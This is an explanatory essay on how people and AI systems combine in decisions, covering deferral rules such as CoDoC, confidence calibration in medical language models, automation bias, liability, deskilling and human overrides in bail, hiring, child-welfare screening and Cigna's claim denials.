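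The idea is plausible, but the formula is unsuitable for setting policy. It holds only when both parties are barely better than guessing. It also makes the permitted correlation rise with accuracy, whereas according to the accompanying explanation, near-perfect parties need a correlation close to zero. The result also doesn't cover discussions in which a person and a machine reach an answer that neither had at first.

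Ferrario proves that a pair can never achieve what he calls complementarity by choosing one of its two answers, but the pair can still beat both the person and the machine alone. His theorem compares the pair with an imaginary judge who always picks the better answer in each case, which no pair can outdo by choosing between the same answers. The participants who scored 90% on the birds would fail this test if the imaginary judge scored 95%, even though they clearly beat both people and machine alone.

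His analysis is more useful for showing how numerical estimates differ from yes-or-no decisions. If a repair will cost £2,000, and an assessor estimates £1,800 while a program estimates £2,200, the average is exactly right although both were wrong. Two probabilities for a yes-or-no question can't fall on both sides of the truth in this way. If the answer is yes, and a doctor gives it a 60% chance while a program gives it 80%, any average of the two is further from the truth than the program's estimate. Averaging probabilities can still beat both over many cases, because the doctor is closer in some and the program is closer in others.

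### How much do people's and machines' errors overlap?

Byun and Wilder, who found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction, also asked what someone should do with a machine of uncertain quality. A scientist can easily collect a model's predictions for 100 experiments and compare them with her own, but she would have to run the experiments to find out how good the predictions are.

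They proved that if the model's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from hers, and its predictions carry at least some minimum amount of information, she can expect to improve by giving them a little weight. If the errors go in the same direction, this guarantee holds only when her own predictions are poor enough or the model is informative enough to compensate. This result concerns augmentation, since it compares her performance with the model's help to her performance alone.

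The correlation between the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and people's errors was 0.96 on a general forecasting test and 0.22 on predictions about 43 social science experiments. On the forecasting test, giving the model's predictions a safe amount of weight produced no measurable gain. The 0.96 figure needs caution because something about the data or its scale is unusual. The human forecasts in that data had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice what always saying 50% would give.

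Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation to 0.50 on the forecasting test and to −0.34 on the social science experiments. On the social science experiments, the safe combination had a squared error about 6% lower than the best use of the human predictions alone. The instruction made the model less accurate but more useful to the person. An institution that picks software by its score on a public test could therefore miss software that would help its staff more.

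### Do laboratory tasks understate real teams?

An experienced radiologist who has used the same program for two years might object that these experiments have little to do with her work. She knows which shadows the program tends to misclassify, and she can read the patient's notes or ring the surgeon. Participants in an experiment are usually using the program for the first time and have only what is on the screen.

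In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 cases. Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback on whether participants had been right. Without it, even capable people can't learn when to trust the machine.

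Synergy was +0.12 when participants got feedback and −0.17 when they didn't, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the machine also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help only people who can check whether they tend to come with right answers. People without feedback may simply find them persuasive.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. No experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations. But in three studies with detailed enough records, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually moved towards a better machine only when they had useful signals to learn from.

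The newer analysis offers a little more support for the objection. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from generative AI than other participants. If the experiments rely too heavily on crowdworkers, their results will understate how much AI can help professionals. But this finding concerns augmentation, and professionals who gain more from a machine could still do worse than the machine alone.

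Many real workplaces also lack feedback. An asylum official rarely learns what happened to someone she refused, and judges have the same problem with the defendants they jail. An experiment without feedback may resemble their work more closely than one with it. In radiology, a biopsy or later scan often shows whether the radiologist or the machine was right, but the result may arrive months later and go to someone else. A hospital could send the radiologist these results with her first answer and the machine's, which would give her the practice with feedback that most experiments left out.

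The better argument for real teams is probably that the person has information the AI lacks. Such information helped the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, and it also makes a person's mistakes differ from the machine's. But this advantage shrinks as institutions give their software the full case file.

### Do stronger machines leave people less to add?

The opposite objection is that the experiments overstate how useful people are, because machines have improved since. In the 2024 trial of written medical cases, GPT-4 alone already scored higher than the doctors who used it.

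The correction conditions show why a better machine makes it harder for the pair to beat either alone. Suppose a person is right 85% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the machine. The more accurate the machine is, the more likely it is to be right when the two disagree, so the person has to be better at telling when to overrule it.

| Machine's accuracy | Most the person could add | How much likelier the person must be to hold out when right than when wrong |
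|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5 points | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 4.3 points | 3.4 times |
| 99% | 0.9 points | 17.5 times |

The bowel specialists were 2.7 times as likely to hold out when they were right as when they were wrong. That would be enough to improve on the machine in the first row but not in the second. For the MRI radiologists, the ratio was only 1.1, which would not be enough in any row. Few people could meet the last row's requirement from a glance at the case, though someone with decisive information might, such as a doctor who knows that the scan belongs to another patient.

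The human contribution worth having therefore changes as the machine improves. A second opinion based on the same image loses most of its value as the machine approaches perfection. Information the machine lacks stays valuable for longer, because it bears on the cases the machine still gets wrong. The table's assumption of independent errors is too pessimistic for a person who has such information, and too optimistic for one who has difficulty with the same cases as the machine.

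Average accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. In the MRI study, the radiologists corrected 203 of the machine's wrong answers and changed 249 of its right answers to wrong ones. If the errors they removed were, on average, at least a quarter more harmful than the errors they introduced, patients would have been better off with the radiologists involved. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about bail and radiology, where a person may be worth including if she prevents a few disastrous errors but introduces some minor ones. A hospital that keeps its radiologists for this reason should record how serious the errors they remove and introduce are, since they might just as easily introduce the serious ones.

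Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add that synergy is only relative and that the resources needed to achieve it vary. A person and a machine who are each right 55% of the time achieve synergy if they reach 60% together, but no hospital should rely on them. A pair can also improve overall while getting worse for one group of patients. A gain of one percentage point may not justify doubling the time a doctor spends on each case, especially if other patients are waiting.

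They also point out that nobody can observe synergy while making a decision, because measuring it requires knowing the right answers. If those take a year to arrive, the hospital may have replaced the software by then. The new version could be more accurate and still produce less synergy, if the mistakes it no longer makes are the ones the doctors used to catch.

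## How can each case be sent to a person or to a machine?

In division by case, software has to find the cases that a person would decide better. A model predicts the answer to each case and estimates the chance that it is wrong, and a deferral rule then either keeps the prediction or passes the case to a person. Either the model or a person decides each case, so nobody has to choose between conflicting answers, which the radiologists in the knee MRI study did badly. But this method depends heavily on the estimate, because no person sees a wrong prediction if its estimated chance of error is low.

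### When should the machine pass a case on?

C. K. Chow, an engineer, worked out the basic rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and returned to it in 1970. The machine could name a character or reject it, and a rejection cost less than an error. Chow's rule is to reject a case when the chance of error times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of a rejection. If an error costs £100 and a rejection costs £10, the machine should reject every case with more than a 10% chance of error.

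This rule treats the person as a fixed expense, although people make mistakes too. Under a fuller rule, a case goes to the person when the machine's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of her time. If m and h are the chances that the machine and the person are wrong, L is the loss from an error and c is the cost of the person's time, the condition is m × L > h × L + c, or m − h > c / L.

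With an error at £500 and the person's time at £20, she should get a case only if she is more than four percentage points less likely to be wrong. Suppose the machine has a 40% chance of error on a very obscure case and the person has a 45% chance. Chow's rule would reject the case, but the fuller rule leaves it with the machine. Researchers often express the cost of time as a fraction of an error. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), for example, charges 0.05 of an error for each consultation in one experiment, which sets the required gap at five points. (If a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, m × L and h × L have to become sums over both kinds of error.)

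### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an office has 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones. The model gets 2% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones wrong, and the person gets 8% and 15% wrong.

| Who decides | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Person alone | 64 | 30 | 94 |
| Perfect routing | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Routing when 50 hard cases look easy | 16 | 37.5 | About 54 |

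The person is less accurate than the machine overall, but perfect routing still removes 30 of the machine's 76 errors, and she reads only 200 cases. In the last row, the model estimates a low chance of error on 50 hard cases and keeps them. It gets 15 of those wrong, and the person gets 22 or 23 of the other 150 wrong.

Routing still works fairly well here despite this kind of mistake. Each hard case that the machine keeps adds 0.15 expected errors, so routing beats the machine alone as long as the person gets at least some of the hard cases. High staff costs are a bigger problem, because the machine should keep every case if the person's time on a case costs more than 15% of what an error costs.

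### Training the model and the rule together

An engineer can train a model first and add a rule for when to defer to a person afterwards. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed training the two together, which they called learning to defer. A model of limited size that is trained alone may use much of its capacity on cases that a person would handle better. In joint training, the model's errors on cases it passes to a person don't count against it, so it can specialise in the rest.

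Each training example must include the case, the right answer and the person's decision. The aim is to minimise the number of errors made by whoever decides, whether person or machine. Standard training methods can't do this directly, because they adjust a model in small steps and a small step usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) provides a substitute measure that changes smoothly as the model changes. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the substitute also minimises the errors.

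In their method, a model that chooses between ten diagnoses gets an eleventh option, "pass on". Training raises the score of the right diagnosis in every example, and the score of "pass on" only in examples where the person was right. After training, a case goes to the person if "pass on" has the highest score. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the ideal rule that this method approximates, which is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. This is the fuller rule with no penalty for using the person's time. If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and people get 85% of such cases right, the case goes to a person.

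### Giving the person a shorter list

A machine can also narrow the options and leave the choice to the person. It produces a prediction set, which is a list of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. To build one, an engineer takes perhaps 1,000 past cases with known diagnoses and looks up the score the model gave to each true diagnosis. She then finds the cut-off that 95% of those scores exceed. For a new patient, the list contains every diagnosis that scores above the cut-off. The list might have one diagnosis for a clear case and six for a confusing one.

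Suppose a doctor choosing among ten diagnoses is right 70% of the time. A machine gives her a shorter list that contains the right diagnosis for 95% of patients, and when it does, she picks correctly 85% of the time. If she has to choose from the list, she will be right in 0.95 × 0.85, or 81%, of cases. If the machine cut the lists until only 80% contained the right diagnosis, she could be right at most 80% of the time, however well she chose. The 95% is an average over all patients, and lists with a single diagnosis may be wrong more often. A hospital that wants the machine to settle those cases alone would need to measure their error rate separately.

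Eleni Straitouri and others have studied how such lists could help people and machines do better together. Campagner and colleagues note that Giovanni De Toni and co-workers showed this kind of complementarity is computationally infeasible in general, so designers have to rely on approximations.

### CoDoC

Hospitals usually buy diagnostic software they can't retrain, which rules out joint training. Google researchers therefore built CoDoC, a deferral rule that works on top of an existing model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023.

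CoDoC learns from records of past cases, which include the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result. For each possible score, it estimates whether the model or the clinicians did better on cases with similar scores. It sends new cases to clinicians when the scores are in a range where clinicians did better.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. When CoDoC sent its doubtful scans to the usual double reading, the combination detected as many cancers as double reading every scan. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per scan.

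The paper makes a stronger claim for a version that sent doubtful scans to a single radiologist and needed only 0.15 readings per scan. It describes this version as more accurate than double reading, but the reported sensitivity was 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading, or about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers detected. Specificity was slightly higher, at 96.5% compared with 96.1%. The researchers generally counted a result as no worse if it was within five percentage points, so a drop in sensitivity of this size could still count as no worse.

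They also tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using data on 23,954 people in Dhaka. It improved the results of three programs but not the two strongest. To check whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers gave the rule an unfair advantage by fitting it to the test cases themselves, and let it defer to radiologists in up to ten separate score ranges. Even then, it barely improved the results. The radiologists may still have been right on some X-rays that the two programs got wrong, but those X-rays could not be identified from the programs' scores.

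All of this was simulated on past cases, so it can't show how clinicians would read scans if they saw only the doubtful ones.

### How useful is a language model's stated confidence?

Older diagnostic models produce a numerical score for every image. With a language model, the easiest substitute is to ask for a confidence figure along with the answer. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested in *Answer or Defer?* whether a hospital could use that figure to decide which answers to accept. They gave brain scans to eight models that anyone can download and asked whether each image showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. The scans included 1,206 images from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers.

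The researchers searched for the confidence threshold that would accept the most answers while keeping their error rate below a limit. For the patients' images, no threshold met a 5% limit for any model. With a 10% limit, the best threshold accepted Gemma-4-12B's answers for 24.4% of the images, and no more than 2.5% for any other model. The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing the right answers, so a real hospital would probably do worse.

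Gemma-4-12B's confidence depended mostly on which answer it gave. Across patients and volunteers, it averaged 97% for "yes" answers and about 91% for "no" answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. With a 20% error limit, accepting every "yes" kept more of the patients' images than the best confidence threshold did.

These were fairly small models that were given single slices, and none was good at the task. The reference answers came from outlines that experts had drawn using several types of scan, so some lesions may not have been visible in the image the model received. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems, but they show that a hospital should test a model's stated confidence before relying on it.

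*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports a more favourable result. A medical language model got 93.5% of controlled diagnostic choices right, and its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 88% of the time. Its average confidence was 78.4%, so it was too cautious overall. However, its errors clustered in cases with conflicting evidence, where it was overconfident, and those are the cases a deferral rule most needs to catch. Newer GPT models were not clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

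Poor calibration is partly fixable. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Ji Young Byun (2026) found that neither larger models nor different prompts fixed overconfidence in answers about medical images, and recommends correcting the confidence scores afterwards against known results. The cost rule needs this correction, but lowering every 97% to 83% doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the ranking is poor, recalibration will lead the hospital to pass more cases to people without showing which answers are wrong.

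A hospital can use its own labelled cases to set a safer threshold. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) compared ways of doing this in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, using five models that answer questions about medical images. When they accepted every answer with at least 80% confidence, the error rate exceeded a 20% limit in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure where any answers were accepted. When they chose the threshold that just met the limit on local cases, the error rate on new cases exceeded it in 14 of 36 combinations, because a threshold can meet the limit by luck. Their preferred method requires a statistical upper bound on the error rate, rather than the observed rate, to be under the limit, and it exceeded the limit on new cases in one of 20 combinations.

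This safety leaves the machine with fewer cases. On one dataset, 1,000 local questions were enough to certify 37.6% of answers across the five models at the 20% limit, if half of them were used to retrain the confidence measure. No answers qualified at the 5% limit. Few hospitals would accept one wrong answer in five without review, so these models could not yet take over much work on their own.

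In some doubtful cases, getting more information helps more than changing who decides. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, had GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 choose whether to diagnose a patient, ask for one more piece of information or pass the case to a clinician. Each model received the same 200 descriptions of invented patients, and in 137 cases they did not all choose the same action. Qwen asked for more information half the time even when the description was complete. A hospital that switched models could therefore send its doctors a very different set of cases without changing its policy.

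### When the mix of cases changes

A deferral rule can fail after a distribution shift even if the model reads each image as well as before. Gemma-4-12B answered "yes" for 61.6% of the patients' images with a lesion and 29.8% of those without one. At a cancer clinic where 700 of 1,000 images show a lesion, it would give 431 correct "yes" answers and 89 wrong ones, so 17% of its "yes" answers would be wrong. At a general clinic where only 100 of 1,000 images show one, it would give 62 correct and 268 wrong, so 81% would be wrong. A hospital that accepted every "yes" under a 20% error limit would meet the limit at the cancer clinic but far exceed it at the general one.

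Testing on the wrong population can also make the wrong model look best. The two models that looked safest on the healthy volunteers were the least likely to answer "yes", and both were among the worst at finding the patients' tumours.

Relearning the deferral rule on local cases can help when a model moves to a new site. When CoDoC's researchers moved their mammography model to an American screening centre, its accuracy fell. They left the model unchanged and learned a new deferral rule from 8,783 local cases. In a simulation, the new rule led to 96 recalls per 1,000, compared with 127 for a single radiologist, while detecting cancer at the same rate and requiring 55% fewer human readings.

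### Too few records of human decisions

A rule for assigning cases depends on estimates of the person's error rate as well as the model's, and many institutions have few cases with both a human decision and a confirmed outcome. Suppose an office has records of 50 hard cases, and the person got eight wrong while the model got 15 wrong. The person's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%, and the model's from 19% to 44%. Those ranges overlap, so the office can't be sure that hard cases should go to the person.

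Rare conditions make this worse. For one American hospital, CoDoC had only 26 cancers to learn from. With so few cases, many thresholds fit the records equally well, and some will do badly on new patients. To address this, Dvijotham and colleagues smoothed the estimates across neighbouring scores, which worked better than a plain threshold search when data were scarce.

Once routing starts, new records of people's performance come only from the cases they receive. Their accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists in which specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They built a deferral rule that accounts for the time and the person's recent accuracy. It did better than a fixed rule, but the experts were mostly simulated, and the researchers had exaggerated the fatigue in the chest X-ray test. They also point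 out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a tired expert has recovered, and that managers could misuse the performance records to monitor individual workers.

### When people run out of time

Suppose that staff in the office with 1,000 cases can take only 100 of the 200 hard ones. The machine has to decide the other 100 hard cases, and total errors rise from 46 to 61.

When staff capacity is limited, it becomes more important to rank cases by m − h, the improvement a person would bring, and not just by the machine's chance of error. Suppose the office also gets 100 cases with so little evidence that the machine errs on 45% of them and the person on 43%. Passing on the cases where the machine is least certain would fill all 100 places with these and prevent two errors, while giving the places to hard cases would prevent 15. Managers can get the same result by raising c, the value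 placed on the person's time, until the number of cases passed on matches what staff can handle.

Giving the easy cases to a machine also saves a smaller share of people's time than the share of cases it decides. If an easy case takes a person five minutes and a hard one takes 15, a machine that decides the easy 80% of cases saves only 57% of the time.

A change in the type of cases can quickly use up experts' capacity to review them. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the digestive tract at a different resolution from its training images. Its accuracy was 68%, and it reached 85% only on the quarter of images where it was most certain. Experts would have had to read the other 75%, and the model still missed 39% of the abnormalities in the quarter it kept. After such a change, keeping the same certainty threshold sends staff more cases than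 they can read, while passing on the same number of cases leaves the machine to decide some it should have passed on.

### What if people see only hard cases?

The person's error rates of 8% and 15% were measured when she saw every kind of case. After routing begins, she sees only hard ones. She may tire sooner, become too ready to find disease because so many of her cases have it, or lose practice on ordinary cases. If her error rate on hard cases rose from 15% to 20%, total errors would increase from 46 to 56. At 30%, routing would be no better than the machine alone.

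The office can reduce this risk by sending her a random 5% of the cases the machine would otherwise keep. With perfect routing, that means 40 easy cases per 1,000. They take her a little over three hours, and she makes about two more errors on them than the machine would have. But she keeps some practice on ordinary work, and the office gets new records of her decisions on these cases. The office can also use the sample, like the housing requests opened at random, to estimate how often the machine is wrong about cases it would otherwise have settled alone.

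## Do people catch a machine's errors when they have the last word?

A person who reviews a machine's recommendations can correct its errors, but she can also overturn recommendations that were right. If a program makes 1,000 recommendations and ten are wrong, a reviewer might catch half of the wrong ones and overturn 1% of the other 990. She corrects five errors and introduces about ten. After paying someone to read 1,000 cases, the office ends up with about 15 wrong decisions instead of ten.

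This reviewer is careful by ordinary standards, since she leaves 99% of the right recommendations alone, but there are so many of them that she still adds more errors than she removes. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that she catches, and s the share of right recommendations that she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c > (1 − e) × s, or equivalently, c / s > (1 − e) / e. This is the earlier condition for beating the machine alone, written as rates. When the machine is wrong 1% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, but she is only 50 times as likely.

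| Machine's error rate | c / s must be more than | Right recommendations that a reviewer who catches half the errors can afford to spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1 in 18 |
| 5% | 19 | 1 in 38 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 in 198 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 in 1,998 |

With a program that is wrong 5% of the time, the same reviewer would correct 25 errors and introduce about ten. Better software can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, even if she works exactly as before.

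The condition, like average accuracy, gives all errors equal weight. In the first example, review still does more good than harm if the errors she corrects are on average at least twice as harmful as those she introduces.

Review can fail because c is too low or s is too high. Automation bias lowers c. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software after seeing it make mistakes, raises s. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that research on automation bias mostly concerns diagnosis, where someone could in principle know the right answer, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do. The division isn't strict, since the radiologists in the knee MRI study were making diagnoses and still overrode the machine too often.

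### Following wrong advice

The clearest experiment on automation bias in medicine is by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

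No patient's care depended on these readings, and the program was wrong on 12 of 40 scans, far more often than programs in clinical use. These conditions could exaggerate the effect, or they could understate it, since frequent errors give people more reason to be suspicious. The experiment shows that even experts are susceptible, but not how many errors they would let through in a real screening programme.

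Experience protected readers better in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% as unremarkable with the software and 63% without it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune.

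Software can also mislead by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. This kind of error is especially hard to fix with a warning or a second look, because nothing on the screen marks the place to check.

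Training may not be enough either. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given language-model advice containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In another experiment, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Automation bias may therefore be partly an ordinary willingness to take advice, which usually helps doctors.

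### Watching for something rare

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth reported experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and responded when it occasionally made a double jump. After half an hour they missed noticeably more of the jumps. Someone who reviews the recommendations of good software has a similar job, since she may read 100 sensible ones between errors.

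People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a long shift. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When one picture in 100 did, they missed 30%. If reviewers behave the same way, c falls as the machine improves, even as the break-even condition gets stricter. The errors that remain may also be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones.

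De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on decision software. In many systems, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means opening the file, finding the problem and perhaps explaining it. So a reviewer who is behind schedule can catch up by agreeing more often.

### Who gets blamed for disagreeing?

Reviewers may also agree with the machine because it is legally safer for them. A mock-jury study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 people a short account of a patient with a brain bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage.

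The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Of the participants, 106 of 142 (75%) found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) for the radiologist who read it twice. The gap is 22 percentage points, with a plausible range from 11 to 33. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* announced the study, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026.

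The radiologist disagreed with the AI in both versions, so the study doesn't measure how much jurors punish disagreement itself. It shows only that they care how the disagreement came about. It also doesn't cover the case where the AI misses the bleed and the radiologist accepts the AI's reading.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the penalty for going against the AI. In the study, 2,808 people in the United States and Germany judged a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed after either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Among Americans, a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose scored 5.16 out of 7 for reasonableness if the AI had recommended it, and 4.74 if the AI had recommended the standard one. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 when following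 the AI's advice and 5.03 when going against it. Following the advice therefore raised the score by about 0.4 points at either dose. German doctors and members of the public showed a clear gap for only one of the two doses.

The gap is modest, but a doctor who wants to avoid blame has some reason to agree with the AI whatever she thinks of its advice. Judges may respond to a similar incentive. The economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

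More public scrutiny doesn't necessarily help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have to justify how they decided, and play safe when they expect to be blamed only if something goes badly wrong.

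### Does unaided skill fade?

A reviewer can catch a machine's errors only if she could have done the task reasonably well herself. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested whether that ability declined at four Polish centres after they introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648.

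The drop of six percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study had no comparison group, so it is harder to rule out other causes, such as changes in the patients or the season.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

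| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed clearly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The adjustment eliminated the inexperienced group's apparent gain (31.9% to 36.3%).

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, and in other trials much of the benefit of such software came from very small growths. If the habit of looking for these is the first that endoscopists lose, the Norwegian trial would have missed the loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial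 endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports better later results for trainees who had learned with AI, though it studied only six endoscopists. Loss of skill is a plausible risk that hospitals should measure, but nobody has shown that it is general or lasting.

### Do overrides help?

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large American city who saw a risk score and could ignore it. For each judge, they compared how often released defendants missed court or were arrested again with how often this would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate. As in the New York study, cases were assigned to judges almost at random, which helped them estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if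 released.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the rest. They overrode the algorithm about as often and in similar cases, so a court couldn't identify them by counting overrides. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and in a survey they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not use. The less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

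*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar problem among hiring managers at 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether each applicant was in the top, middle or bottom group, but could still hire whom they liked (NBER, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*). Testing increased new workers' average stay by about 15%, but managers who made more exceptions to the test ended up with hires who left sooner on average. Length of stay is an incomplete measure of a good hire, since a manager might reasonably prefer someone excellent who will leave after a year.

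The best evidence on overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. A technical fault fed some wrong values into the model, so some of the scores they saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions in 11,802 cases from before and after the county introduced the tool.

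When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, screeners sent almost 60% of cases for investigation, compared with about 30% of other cases with displayed scores in that range. Their suspicions were often right, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores and only 15% of the others.

Screeners were worse at overriding scores that were too high. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop such a case. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases with the label and 57% of those that should not have had it, so they were only about 1.3 times as likely to drop a wrongly labelled case as a labelled case in general. That ratio would be far too low to pass the break-even test if every dropped case with a correct label were a mistake. But the label is based only on the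 records, and a screener who has heard the caller may have a good reason to drop a case even when the score is correct.

These screeners had two advantages over most reviewers. They had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned the work before the tool arrived, so they knew how to judge a family from its records. In addition, a person with the right file can see this kind of fault, whereas a bail algorithm's remaining errors mostly concern people who behave unpredictably. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners trained after the tool arrived would do as well, but they can't tell from their data.

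### Bulk approval at Cigna

Some reviewers never have a chance to catch errors. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. When the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a Cigna doctor for denial. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

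At that rate, 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Former executives said that an ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so the company had previously just paid the claims. Cigna expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million by adding one nerve test to the list.

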